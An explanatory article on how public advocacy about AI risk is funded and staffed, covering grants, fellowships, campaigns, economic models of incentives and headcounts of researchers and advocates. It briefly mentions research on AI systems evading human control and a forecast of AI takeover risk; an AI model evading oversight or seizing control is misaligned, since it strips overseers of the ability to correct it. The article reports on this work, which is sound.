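# Funding and careers in full-time public advocacy on AI risk

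## What public advocacy on AI risk is and how it became paid work

Public advocacy on AI risk aims to change what the general public believes or does about the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence causes catastrophe, up to human extinction or permanent loss of human control. Advocates make videos, write newsletters, host podcasts, organise campaigns or speak for organisations. For about a decade, donors worried about AI risk concentrated on persuading governments, universities and AI companies. They turned deliberately to mass audiences only in 2025 and 2026.

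Michaël Trazzi did one such job in the summer of 2025. A former machine-learning engineer who had directed a documentary about a California AI safety bill, he took clips from long interviews with well-known figures in AI and posted one to three of them a day on TikTok and YouTube. He sought funding through *Grow an AI Safety TikTok channel to reach tens of millions*, a proposal on Manifund, a website where donors pick projects to support. He estimated that he spent five or six hours a day looking for material, much of it on podcasts with nothing he could use. Editing and uploading took another two or three hours, which included adapting horizontal video to vertical screens, repairing the sound, correcting subtitles and trying out captions. He asked for $2,000 a week for 20 weeks, a rate he first justified by what he could earn as an engineer in France. Marcus Abramovitch, a donor on the site,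 doubted that posting a few clips a day was full-time work and thought that students could do it for much less. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel on AI risk, replied that it normally takes years to build an audience there and that few people know how.

A salaried advocate may work entirely off screen. ControlAI is a British nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Its job listing *(UK) Creator Outreach Specialist* offers £60,000 to £80,000 a year for writing to video makers, briefing them on AI and commenting on their scripts, often all in one day. The employee must also make sure the finished videos stay on the subject of extinction. ControlAI wants two years' experience in influencer relations, marketing or production, but does not require a background in AI.

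### Neighbouring kinds of work

People in the field also use the word "advocacy" more broadly. *AI safety advocacy*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, includes meetings with decision makers, coalitions of organisations, grassroots mobilisation and the shaping of public perceptions. Work aimed directly at lawmakers, officials and their staff is policy advocacy, and its daily tasks are quite different from those of public advocacy. ControlAI's *(Senior) Policy Advisor* (2026) describes a Washington job whose holder might spend a typical morning emailing dozens of legislative staffers.

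Advertising campaigns sit between the two. *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* (Hardin, 2026) announced that the institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, would spend up to $8 million to rally Americans behind AI regulation, starting in five states. Its television, streaming and online advertisements in North Carolina were meant to convince state lawmakers that time was running out, according to *NC ad campaign calls for AI regulations to protect what's human* (Cardinal & Pine, 2026). The campaign is public advocacy because it seeks to influence lawmakers through pressure from ordinary viewers, and its staff need broadcasting skills more than lobbying contacts.

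Some people do both research and public advocacy. Jeffrey Ladish founded the nonprofit Palisade Research to study how AI systems can evade human control. He later concluded that such research had become plentiful and that the field lacked people to explain it, and he has since appeared in a viral video with Senator Bernie Sanders, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. 80,000 Hours gives Yoshua Bengio and Daniel Kokotajlo as examples of researchers who also advocate. Research funding can pay for advocacy too, as when a scientist on a research salary spends a few hours a week giving interviews.

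Journalists report events and follow the evidence to whatever conclusion it supports, while advocates start with a change in belief that they want to bring about. The Frame Fellowship, a San Francisco programme for people who make content about AI, recruits from newsrooms. *Meet the Fellows* lists an autumn 2026 group that includes a former CNBC correspondent, a BBC and CNN video journalist who plans a channel on cases of AI harm, and an investigative reporter who will work with The Midas Project, a watchdog group that scrutinises AI companies. The reporter may keep exactly the same methods, but his host campaigns on the conduct of the companies he will cover, which a newspaper editor would normally forbid.

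Field-building means recruiting and training people who will themselves work on AI risk. The proposal for Manifund's *Gen-Z-focused multimedia project that will raise awareness of AI safety and x-risk* combines field-building with public advocacy. The project would produce essays, lectures and short videos for a mainstream audience, and aims to increase the number of people who go on to study or work in the field. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, the danger of extinction or an equally permanent disaster.) One video can serve both aims, but success is measured differently for each, since twenty able recruits from an audience of a thousand would be an excellent result for field-building and a negligible one for changing public opinion.

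### Ways of being paid

Money reaches public advocates by eight main routes.

- A salary comes from an organisation that employs the advocate, sometimes part time, as with the content creator's job at the campaign group PauseAI that effective altruism's *Opportunities Board* listed at £25,000 to £80,000.
- A project grant pays for a stated piece of work over a fixed period, with no promise of renewal.
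- In regranting, a funder gives a budget to chosen individuals, who decide which projects receive it.
- A fellowship is a paid, fixed-term programme that trains people and introduces them to employers or funders; the first round of *The Frame Fellowship* offered flights, housing, meals and a stipend for eight weeks.
- Small-donor patronage consists of many modest gifts or subscriptions that let a person keep working.
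- Advertising income is the share of advertisers' payments that a platform such as YouTube passes on to the owner of a channel.
- Sponsorship is payment to a creator for including a message or topic in their content.
- Personal savings cover whatever is left: Trazzi paid himself for only two of the eight or nine months he spent on his documentary, and had to get through the rest by other means.

Independent communicators, who address the public under their own names and are not on an advocacy organisation's staff, often have to combine several of these funding sources. Trazzi financed his film almost entirely from a Manifund grant, with a smaller sum from FLI, and also did paid video work for nonprofits.

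### From elite institutions to mass audiences

Much of the money for work on AI risk has come from effective altruism, a movement for doing the most good with given resources. Its largest grantmaker in this area is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Coefficient Giving's 2016 *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* gives neglect as one reason for funding this work, since most research in the large and growing field of AI was not focused on reducing the risks. Filling that gap called for researchers and institutions where they could work. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that over the decade, rich donors from the technology industry put hundreds of millions of dollars into nonprofits and grants to persuade elite institutions that the danger deserved their attention. The spending also trained people who found work in AI companies, universities, think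 tanks and the federal government.

Some people in the field had another reason to avoid mass audiences. The claim that AI will be powerful is easier to understand than the claim that building it hastily is dangerous. People who take in only the easier claim may conclude that their own country should build it first.

Public attention to AI risk rose sharply in 2023, after the release of the chatbot ChatGPT. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had long specialised in technical alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, but its leaders no longer expected that research to succeed in time. In 2023 MIRI turned to a TED talk, an article in *TIME* and podcast interviews. The *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* credits ChatGPT and similar developments with opening up discussion of extinction, including among policymakers, and puts policy and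 communications ahead of research. One reader of the update predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence and would only discourage people from technical work. Another asked whether staff recruited for technical ability could do a job that needed different skills.

MIRI turned only partly to the public. In its 2024 communications strategy, it named policymakers and their staff as its main audience. It considered the general public important because elected politicians want to please their constituents. The institute planned a short book for general readers but left protests and grassroots organising to others.

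Other organisations went further in 2025. In May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, hired a national spokesperson. Its announcement, *John Sherman Joins CAIS as Director of Public Engagement*, included plans for emotional video advertisements, podcasts, work with influencers and grassroots events. The center's earlier advertisement for the post, *Director of Public Engagement*, had asked for someone to "inform, inspire, and mobilize the public". That year FLI also opened a fund for online creators, which had supported 30 projects by the spring of 2026. FLI's advertising campaign began in February 2026. The Frame Fellowship planned for ten people in its first round and took 14 in its second.

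The change came partly because advocates found they could buy an audience they had failed to build. ControlAI's own YouTube videos from 2025 and 2026 had drawn just over 8,000 views in total when The Philadelphia Inquirer compared them with the group's paid collaborations, one of which reached 1.6 million. Advocates also had reason to try to reach the public. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among its possible concerns about AI, below job losses and damage to human relationships. A decade of effort directed at elites had done little to change that, since few of those grants were for talking to the public. Meanwhile, discontent with AI companies was growing on both the left and the right, and advocates saw an opportunity.

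Some critics of public advocacy on AI risk object to its message. According to the newspaper, most AI experts in academia and industry see no scientific support for claims that AI poses an imminent danger to humanity. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of the technology. Merve Hickok, who heads a nonprofit that promotes fairness and accountability in AI, says money on both sides has polarised the field and drawn policymakers away from the effects of existing systems on civil rights.

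The principal funders and buyers of this work are few:

- Coefficient Giving distributes mainly the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna.
- Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype employee, is another of the movement's most influential donors.
- FLI pays for creators' projects and runs campaigns of its own.
- Manifund channels money from regranters and small donors to individual projects.
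- ControlAI sponsors videos on established channels.

### What is in dispute, and the evidence for it

The evidence is mixed on whether public advocacy has too few paid jobs. 80,000 Hours cites a survey in which AI safety leaders picked advocacy as the most under-resourced part of the field relative to its importance. However, the guide's definition of advocacy includes lobbying, so the result does not show that public advocacy alone is under-resourced. The guide calls the job market small but also says that growing organisations struggle to find good candidates. The Frame Fellowship had hundreds of applications for its second round, yet MIRI named staffing as the main constraint on its communications. Jobs and suitable candidates can both be scarce if employers want a rare combination of abilities. MIRI wanted excellent communicators who use only valid arguments and share its outlook, and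 it found plenty of people with only one or two of those qualities.

If jobs are scarce, the cause could be that donors distrust mass persuasion, that its results are hard to measure, that research has more prestige, or that too few people are suited to the work. Each cause would need a different remedy. For example, more grants would do little to fix a shortage of candidates, and someone whose grant has run out would get little help from more training.

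The duration of funding matters as much as the amount. Trazzi's request covered 20 weeks, and the first Frame Fellowship lasted eight. The programme's organisers report in *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety* that 60 per cent of the first fellows went on to receive funding, contracts or partnerships, from FLI and ControlAI among others. That is a good placement rate, but it also means that fellows often moved between funders in the same small circle, where one or two donors changing their minds could affect many fellows at once.

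Payment may also alter what the public hears. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Media Accelerator*, the fund for creators, requires them to disclose its support, and in September 2026 it gave priority to three topics: the industry's race to replace people, incidents and growing harms, and loss of control. The first Frame fellows had to devote 60 per cent of their output to AI's effects on society. Such terms influence which subjects creators cover but don't dictate their opinions. Hank Green, a science broadcaster who made a paid video with ControlAI, still told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he leaned towards thinking it silly that AI would kill everyone. A subtler worry is that ties to AI companies leave some things unsaid. Moskovitz and Tallinn were early investors in Anthropic, a leading AI company, and Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, sees a risk that people in AI safety are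 too close to the companies to propose measures that would hurt them.

Opponents of regulation also pay for messaging. International Business Times UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* describes a *WIRED* investigation into Build American AI, a nonprofit with ties to technology investors. The group reportedly paid influencers to praise American AI, and some of the posts were labeled as ads but didn't make clear who was paying.

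The evidence on all these points is uneven. Grant records give names and amounts but little information about results. For example, the entry for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Narrative Project* (2026) lists a recipient, a sum of $250,000 and a two-sentence purpose. Surveys of leaders record the opinions of people who often run the organisations that would receive the money. Personal accounts and organisational histories explain how people made a living or chose a strategy, but those who gave up early are less likely to have written one.

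Figures on results come mostly from interested parties. The Frame Fellowship's organisers counted more than 260 pieces of content and an estimated seven million views in eight weeks, but had no comparison group to show what the same experienced creators would have made without the fellowship. Cost estimates are rare, as *How cost effective are AI safety YouTubers?* notes. Mox, a San Francisco venue, promoted its own creator fellowship with a figure of about 120 minutes of viewing per dollar, but viewing time is weak evidence that viewers changed their minds. Experiments can test persuasion directly, though usually over days or weeks. The only evidence on careers and movements that last decades comes from other causes, which had different donors, media and opponents.

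## Theory: why research attracts money and status more easily than communication

Donors have long favoured research over public advocacy, perhaps simply because they judged it more useful. But several pressures would direct more money and prestige to research even if donors valued the two equally: persuasion is hard to measure, nobody has much reason to pay for a warning that everyone hears, a careless speaker may do harm, and employers find a research record easier to judge than a public one. Economists and philosophers have analysed these pressures, mostly in other contexts. Each explanation depends on assumptions that hold for only some funders and jobs.

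### Papers and changed minds

Standard economic theory long implied that employers should tie pay to results, yet most employees receive a fixed wage. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explained this by pointing out that most jobs contain several tasks, some much easier to measure than others. Their main illustration is the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics of such schemes expect teachers to spend more time on the skills in the test and less on curiosity, creative thinking and writing. (In 1989 a South Carolina teacher went further and gave her pupils the answers.)

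In the model, an agent divides her effort among tasks. The effort produces a benefit B for the principal, meaning the employer or funder, and has a cost C for the agent. The principal cannot see the effort itself, only a signal of it that contains random error, and pays a fixed sum plus a rate α for each unit of the signal. For a single task, the best rate is the one that maximises the joint gain

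B − C − ½rα²σ²

where r is the agent's dislike of risk and σ² is the variance of the error. The last term is the cost of making her income depend on luck. The noisier the signal, the lower the best rate, and for a task that leaves no signal the principal has nothing to attach a rate to. With several tasks there is a further problem, because they compete for the same hours.

Suppose a funder supports someone who writes papers on AI risk and also explains them to the public. She likes the work, and on a flat salary she would work 40 hours a week and divide them however the funder asked. Papers are useless if nobody hears of them, and without papers she has nothing to explain, so let the value of her week be the square root of (hours on papers × hours on explaining). An even split gives √(20 × 20) = 20. Now suppose the funder, who can count papers but not changed minds, adds a bonus for each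 paper. Only writing earns her extra money, so she moves all 40 hours to papers and the value of her week falls to √(40 × 0) = 0. Even if she works 50 hours to earn more bonuses, the value stays at zero because she spends no time explaining, and the funder pays more.

The loss is total only because the formula makes each task worthless without the other, and it would be smaller if papers had some value of their own. Holmstrom and Milgrom show more generally that the harder one task is to measure, the weaker the reward should be for any other task that competes with it for time. A funder can create the problem without offering a bonus, as long as grantees expect it to look at their list of publications before renewing their grants.

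Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who runs the French think tank CeSIA, complains in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026) that "there is no h-index for minds changed". (A scientist has an h-index of 20 if 20 of her papers have each been cited at least 20 times.) He adds that funders treat repetition as redundancy. Novelty is the main value of a research project, whereas an official may start to take a danger seriously only after hearing about it from several independent people. A funder who scores proposals for originality will therefore mark down the fourth group with the same message, even though that group may be the one that convinces the official. If the official is convinced, nobody will be able to tell which of the four groups was responsible.

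This argument overstates the advantage of research in one respect. A count of papers does not measure how much safer they make anyone, so the funder in the example can't really measure either task. Communicators' work can also be counted, in views, but a funder who pays by the view can expect them to pursue whatever attracts viewers, at the expense of accuracy or viewers' understanding.

The model doesn't imply that funders should avoid work they cannot measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that a fixed wage can be the best contract, and they suggest this is why a publication might pay a freelance writer by the word and a staff reporter a salary. They also find that an employer should put the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another, with strong incentives only in the first. A funder of AI risk work who followed this advice would hire researchers and communicators separately,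 judge the researchers partly by their output, and give the communicators salaries or long grants. This is closer to patronage than to the short project grants many communicators depend on. A donor who avoids communication altogether needs another reason, such as having to justify each grant to someone else.

### Who pays for a warning

A successful public warning makes everybody safer, including people who paid nothing for it. Economists call this a public good. Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that large groups tend to underprovide public goods even when all their members want them, because each member's contribution makes almost no difference and each member benefits whether or not they contribute.

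A campaign that cost $1 million and was worth $10 to each of a million people would produce benefits worth ten times its cost. But someone who gives $10 pays for only one hundred-thousandth of the campaign, so her gift buys her about a hundredth of a cent of benefit. She is better off keeping the money and hoping that others pay. By contrast, a company that expects to lose $50 million from regulation that might follow could spend $1 million opposing the campaign and still come out well ahead if it won.

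Olson's theory implies that small groups with large stakes will organise more easily than large groups with small stakes, and lobbying on AI in Brussels fits this pattern. Senior European Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI in 2023, according to a count by the watchdog Corporate Europe Observatory that Segerie cites. Of these, 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics. Officials also want companies' technical knowledge, so unequal incentives may not fully explain the imbalance.

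The theory assumes that people weigh only their own benefit. A donor who cares about everyone's safety would pay $1 million for $10 million of benefit to everyone, which would explain why public advocacy on AI risk depends so heavily on a few rich altruists. Olson's other solution was to offer contributors something that non-contributors do not get, such as a journal or insurance. A podcaster can similarly offer bonus episodes or a private discussion group. This can work, but subscribers are then partly buying entertainment or company, which the podcaster has to keep supplying.

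In Olson's usual cases, people generally know they want the benefit, as a worker who hasn't joined the union knows he would like higher wages. But many of the people who would benefit from a warning about AI do not yet believe in the danger, so they wouldn't pay for the warning even if they could buy it privately, like a smoke alarm. The money has to come from people who are already convinced and want others to hear the warning.

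Research on AI risk is also largely a public good, so Olson's argument cannot by itself explain why research does better than communication. Part of the reason is probably that research has by-products that institutions will pay for. An AI company can use a method for making models follow instructions in its own products, and a university gets teaching and reputation from the researchers it employs. A video arguing that AI companies are reckless has no comparable buyer, apart from advertisers. Still, many people have evidently paid for warnings that benefit everyone. Segerie notes that by 2025 the United Nations climate convention had admitted 3,907 non-governmental organisations as observers, though some of those represent industry and the environmental movement has had more than fifty years to grow.

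### The fear of doing harm

A poor paper on AI risk usually wastes only its author's time and the grant, while a poor argument put to millions of people could make the issue partisan or push lawmakers into a bad rule that is hard to repeal. Segerie acknowledges this as the standard case for funding research first. He replies that AI policy is already partisan and existing regulation already flawed. Both claims are true, but both problems could get worse.

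*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows how harm can occur even when everyone involved is careful and well-meaning. In its model, several people all want the common good, and any one of them can take an action that affects everybody. Each estimates the action's value with some random error. A harmful action will therefore go ahead if even one person overestimates its value badly enough. One of the paper's examples is Thomas Austin, who created a lasting plague by releasing rabbits in Australia in 1859, when many other landowners could have done the same and had not.

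If N people each misjudge a harmful action with probability p, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them acts is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If ten speakers are each considering a public statement that would do more harm than good, and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of misjudging it, the chance that all ten stay silent is 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent. The chance that at least one speaks is therefore about 65 per cent. With twenty speakers, it rises to about 88 per cent.

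These figures apply to public advocacy only if three conditions hold. First, the speakers' errors must be independent, but people who warn about AI tend to read the same writers and share their mistakes. If all ten always erred together, the risk would fall back to 10 per cent. Second, one act must be enough to do the damage. That is plausible for someone who publishes a dangerous technical detail, but much less so for one more video saying that AI could escape human control. Third, and most importantly, the statement must be harmful, which the formula cannot determine. If the statement is beneficial, having ten independent speakers is desirable because it makes it almost certain that somebody will make the statement.

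Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position make themselves less likely to act alone. They can pool their information, hold a vote, or demand a higher estimated benefit before going ahead. In one version of the model, where actions are on average neither good nor bad, a lone agent should act on any estimated benefit above zero. The threshold rises to 0.54 with two agents and to 1 with four, in units of the typical error. A YouTuber could apply this with fairly little effort by showing a script to a few people likely to disagree with it.

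The same reasoning works in reverse when any one person can block a proposal. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the veto in the United Nations Security Council. If ten veto-holders each wrongly reject a good proposal 10 per cent of the time, it fails 65 per cent of the time.

The chance that a good advocacy project goes unfunded depends partly on how funders' decisions are connected. Suppose three funders each wrongly reject a good project 10 per cent of the time. If any one of them can pay for it alone and they judge independently, all three will reject it once in a thousand cases. If they think alike because they share advisers or hear the same gossip about the applicant, the figure is closer to one in ten. If they judge independently but the project needs money from all three, it goes unfunded 27 per cent of the time. A refusal may also count against an applicant with the next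 funder, who wonders what the first one knew. Advocates who say there are too few donors are therefore talking about judgement as well as money, since a fourth funder with different views would rescue some good projects even if the total budget stayed the same.

A funder whose refusal would block a project may be the most pessimistic of those who have looked at it, so she should lower her bar for funding it, which is the opposite of the remedy for a speaker. Funders who copy one another's caution raise their bar instead.

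Bostrom and colleagues doubt that their principle would have served humanity well in the past. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, though most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against it. The essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points to this concession and argues for the claim in its title. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than the failures, and that in deferential societies the curse may have done some good by offsetting excess caution. That last point matters for AI risk, where people who expected public attention to speed up the race had largely avoided mass audiences for years, so more conformity could easily be a mistake.

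### How employers judge a career

Two people might each spend three years working on AI risk. One writes five papers, and an employer who has never met her can see where they appeared and who cites them, and can call her co-authors. The other runs a video channel on which she calls for a halt to the development of advanced AI. A media company would understand her audience figures, but an AI company might not consider her at all. A government ministry would find it hard to tell how much of her audience came from skill and how much from luck, and might worry that hiring her would look like endorsing her demand.

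Someone early in her career who is unsure where she will end up has good reason to write papers rather than make videos, even if she thinks videos would do more good, because papers leave her more career options. This pressure is strongest for people who expect to move between institutions that value neutrality. It is much weaker for someone who intends to stay in the media, or for someone like Yoshua Bengio, who already had a scientific reputation when he became a public advocate. A research fellowship can also help its graduates get jobs outside research because employers recognise it. The Frame Fellowship may come to do the same for communicators, but it is very new.

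Organisations face the same pressure. Segerie says that CeSIA gets into technical and diplomatic meetings partly because it looks like a serious institution, and that purely advocacy organisations can advance only so far in international bodies. He says CeSIA removed the page about risks from its website to look more institutional, which he now regrets. He also describes a joint submission to an international consultation by about ten civil society groups, most of which had signed a public call for limits on AI. The final text named no specific risk because its drafters feared that officials would stop reading. CeSIA hesitated for two weeks, then sent its own submission. These are one man's recollections, but they are easier to believe because they reflect badly on his own organisation.

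Academic science offers a better test of whether public communication damages a reputation. The "Sagan effect", named after the astronomer and broadcaster Carl Sagan, is the belief that the more popular a scientist is with the public, the less real science he or she does. Harvard refused Sagan tenure and the National Academy of Sciences rejected his nomination, and his biographers attribute both decisions to this belief. Sagan in fact averaged about one peer-reviewed paper a month from 1957 until his death in 1996. In a 2006 Royal Society survey, scientists described public engagement as done by people who were "not good enough for an academic career".

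*Scientists who engage with society perform better academically* (Jensen, Rouquier and colleagues, 2008) checked the belief against records from the CNRS, France's national research organisation. Its 11,000 scientists must report each year on their work, including talks, interviews and other activities for a general audience. The study matched reports from 2004 to 2006 with publication records. It left out the social sciences, where citation data were poor, and high-energy physics, where there were too few records. After doubtful matches were removed, 3,659 scientists remained. The main measure was the h-index divided by career length in years, which makes older and younger researchers easier to compare.

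| Field | Scientists | Average score, no popularisation | Average score, some popularisation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life sciences | 1,275 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.002 |
| Chemistry | 848 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| Physical sciences | 669 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.04 |
| Engineering | 504 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| Earth sciences and astrophysics | 363 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.04 |

The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if there were no real difference. Scientists who did some popularisation scored higher in all five fields, though in chemistry and engineering the gap could easily be due to chance. They also published more, at 2.38 papers a year compared with an average of 2.28. Among the most productive sixth of researchers, 44 per cent had done some popularisation, compared with 37 per cent of the rest. The least productive quarter popularised slightly less than their colleagues,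 so there is no sign that scientists turned to public work because they had failed at research.

The gaps are modest and do not show that talking to the public improves research. Energetic people may do more of everything, and journalists may call scientists who are already successful. Popularisation was indeed more common in the senior grades, rising from 44 per cent in the lowest grade to 58 per cent in the highest.

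Jensen and colleagues also found that public work had almost no effect on careers, good or bad. The form CNRS scientists used to apply for senior posts had nine lines for summarising twenty years of outreach. A scientist who spends a month on public talks loses a month of work that counts towards promotion, even if nobody holds the talks against her.

The study provides little evidence about people who communicate for a living. About half of CNRS scientists did no popularisation in the three years, and only 4 per cent did ten or more activities. The typical "active" scientist gave a few talks or interviews while drawing a research salary. The French data suggest that a researcher can safely add some public work to her job. They don't show what happens to someone who gives up research to do it full time, as most independent communicators on AI risk would have to do.

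### Carpenters and surveyors

Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group that has since closed, argued in 2025 that American AI governance should have more advocates than researchers. He estimated that it had between three and four researchers for every advocate. He based his argument on arithmetic about support work in general.

Green-Lowe gives the example of a crew with a 300-acre site and a year to build as many houses as possible. With a thousand workers, it makes sense for one to be a full-time surveyor, since a neat layout saves everyone else time. With two workers it would be absurd, because equally good surveying would benefit only one carpenter. If the site had one carpenter and five surveyors, he would retrain a surveyor as a carpenter, even if that took six months and she was brilliant at surveying.

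A simple formula shows how far this reasoning goes. Let there be c carpenters and s surveyors, and let each surveyor raise every carpenter's output by a fraction g. Total output is then proportional to

c × (1 + g × s)

Adding a surveyor adds g × c to the output, and adding a carpenter adds 1 + g × s. With a fixed number of workers, output is highest when these are equal, which means c = s + 1/g, so carpenters should always outnumber surveyors. If each surveyor makes every carpenter 10 per cent more productive and there are 100 workers, the best split is 55 carpenters and 45 surveyors. That assumption is far too generous to surveyors, because it means the forty-fifth raises productivity as much as the first. If each surveyor adds only 1 per cent, all 100 workers should be carpenters.

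Green-Lowe is right about the ratio of advocates to researchers if advocacy is like carpentry and research is like surveying, but that comparison is open to question. He ranks work by its distance from what he thinks matters, a change in the incentives of AI companies. Government comes first because it makes the rules. Advocates who press officials to act are one step away, people who draft laws two, commentators on policy proposals three, and theorists four. A theoretical paper does some good only if a commentator uses it, a drafter uses the comment, an advocate takes up the draft, and an official listens to the advocate.

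Research can have an effect without going through advocates. An official may read a paper, or a company may adopt a safety method without anyone lobbying for it. (Green-Lowe left technical safety research out of his count, so his argument applies only to governance work.) If researchers can reach officials directly, the people who benefit from their work far outnumber the advocates, and support work is worth more than his arithmetic suggests. An advocate can also use a good analysis of liability law for years.

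Green-Lowe's experience in Washington is his best answer to this. In December 2024 he met at least five congressional offices that were surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers. A member of Congress he met two months later did not know that large language models are hard to interpret. These offices needed someone to tell them basic facts, and another paper would not have helped. But an advocacy director is likely to notice and remember the meetings where he was useful. His experience also supports policy advocacy more than public advocacy. A video for a general audience affects the law only if viewers change their minds and politicians notice, so by his own reasoning it is further from the goal than a meeting with a legislator's staff.

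One objection to hiring more advocates is that policy ideas on AI may still be immature, so advocates could win bad policies that later have to be undone. Green-Lowe replied that some measures are better than nothing on any reasonable view, such as requiring a company to get a second opinion from an auditor or insurer before it releases a very expensive model. He also pointed out that waiting might not help, since the technology could change faster than the research on it. His reply is more persuasive for modest measures like audits than for an international halt to AI development, where the details matter far more.

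The formula also assumes that every extra carpenter builds something. Advocates can do more harm than good, for the reasons already given, and a hurried expansion would probably bring in more who do. When people in the field debated a similar proposal in 2022, they generally concluded that much of the outreach would be done poorly and would backfire.

Some people who hire for AI safety organisations prefer technical recruits because, they say, they can teach a technical person to manage but cannot teach a manager enough mathematics to set research priorities. This is a sensible reason to choose a researcher to lead a research team, but it is less relevant to public advocacy, where the job is to hold an audience. Green-Lowe thought that the best advocates were extroverts who enjoy meeting strangers, and that such people seldom choose a career of solitary reading and writing. Segerie is more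 optimistic and says that technical people often do well in advocacy when they work alongside someone who knows the institutions, though both views rest only on personal observation.

### Is political will the bottleneck?

Segerie's essay is the fullest recent argument for moving people from research to advocacy. He says he has "skin in this game" because his think tank does the kind of work he recommends, and he invites readers to discount his claims for that reason. He wants the field to have one advocate, or perhaps three, for each researcher.

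He argues that governments and companies already know of useful safety measures but do not apply them. Laboratories that make synthetic DNA, for example, still have no general legal duty to screen orders for dangerous sequences, although people have called for one for years. He attributes this to a lack of political will, by which he means the number of influential people who are aware of the problem, convinced of it, working on it, or willing to make sacrifices for it. He estimates that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic AI risk.

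That estimate comes from his own meetings, and the data he has gathered to support it are mixed. He searched 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI governance and found the word "takeover" in one of them and "superintelligence" in 15. A reader then had an AI model check the same submissions and found that 108, or 7 per cent, raised the loss of human control or something close to it. Segerie accepted that his search for "takeover" had been too narrow, but after a second look he maintained that fewer than 1 per cent mentioned extinction or human disempowerment, which seems a fair reading of the figures. Submissions from organisations are, however, only indirect evidence of what policymakers have heard.

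He also relies on a forecast by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who had put the risk of an AI takeover at about 45 per cent if the world carried on much as now and 7 per cent under a strong international agreement. Greenblatt told him in the comments that he now expected a smaller reduction, and the essay gives a revised figure of 19 per cent for the risk under an agreement. That would still be a very large reduction. However, these are one forecaster's guesses about the effect of an agreement, and they don't cover whether more advocates would produce one.

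Segerie is less convincing on why officials are unmoved. His remedy assumes they have not heard the argument, but some may have heard it and rejected it. The policy writer Dean Ball says people in global policy circles consider talk of very powerful AI impolite and associate it with American interests. Segerie replies that this is a reason to send advocates who are independent of American companies. Ball also fears that a rush to act would lock in bad rules. Segerie thinks they disagree about this because they differ on how likely a catastrophe is. More conversations might not settle that difference. Richard Ngo, another writer on AI risk, warns that alarm without a concrete proposal can make things worse, for instance by inspiring people to found new AI companies. Segerie partly agrees but says advocates now have plenty of proposals to offer.

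The essay gives only qualified support to people who address the public for a living. Segerie treats policymakers' beliefs and public pressure on policymakers as mostly independent, at least over the few years he thinks are left. He considers policymakers' beliefs the more neglected of the two and thinks a private meeting can reach the people who matter much faster than a video can. One reader objected that elected officials need votes and their advisers answer to those officials, so public concern is one of the main reasons a minister would agree to the meeting. If that reader is right, a donor who funds only private meetings will find many of them hard to arrange.

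## Headcounts and surveys: jobs, training places and stated priorities

Green-Lowe began his case for hiring more advocates with a 2025 headcount that other writers have since quoted. He counted 202.5 full-time equivalent (FTE) researchers in American AI governance and 55.75 FTE advocates, or about 3.6 researchers for every advocate. People writing about jobs in the field also use reviews of training programmes, surveys of leaders and counts of job adverts. Most of these figures cover much more than public advocacy.

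### Counting researchers and advocates

Green-Lowe built his list in a few hours from the websites of relevant organisations, with some help from LinkedIn. He counted people with titles like "researcher", "fellow" or "policy analyst" as researchers, and people with titles like "government relations associate", "communications director" or "engagement specialist" as advocates. He divided managers and support staff according to how much of each kind of work their organisation did, and counted people as half if they seemed to spend only part of their time on AI governance.

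He left out government employees, most professors and students, technical safety researchers, and anyone whose organisation mainly recruits, raises funds or runs conferences. He also left out groups based in Britain, although he thought much of their work would be useful in Washington. Three of these, GovAI, Apollo Research and the Center for Long-Term Risk, had 64 research posts between them. He omitted Epoch AI's 22 staff because they mostly study trends in AI rather than how to govern it. He excluded the ten people at his own Center for AI Policy because most of the field's institutional donors had refused to fund it and he expected his colleagues to need jobs elsewhere soon.

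Reversing these choices one at a time changes the ratio only moderately:

| Version of the count | Researchers | Advocates | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| As Green-Lowe gave it | 202.5 | 55.75 | 3.6 |
| With his own ten staff, all as advocates | 202.5 | 65.75 | 3.1 |
| With Epoch AI's 22 staff as researchers | 224.5 | 55.75 | 4.0 |
| With the 64 British research posts | 266.5 | 55.75 | 4.8 |

Sorting people by job title matters more. A policy analyst at a campaigning organisation may spend half her week with congressional staff but be counted as a researcher because of her title. If 50 of the 202.5 researchers should have been counted as advocates, the ratio would fall to 1.4.

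Green-Lowe anticipated part of this objection. He supposed that 200 researchers each spend a tenth of their time on advocacy and are half as effective per hour as professional advocates, since they get less practice and can't justify paying for directories of congressional staff. That adds the equivalent of ten advocates and removes 20 researchers, leaving roughly 180 researchers to 65 advocates, or 2.8 to one. The tenth is a guess, though, and he suspects that researchers overestimate how much of their work reaches officials.

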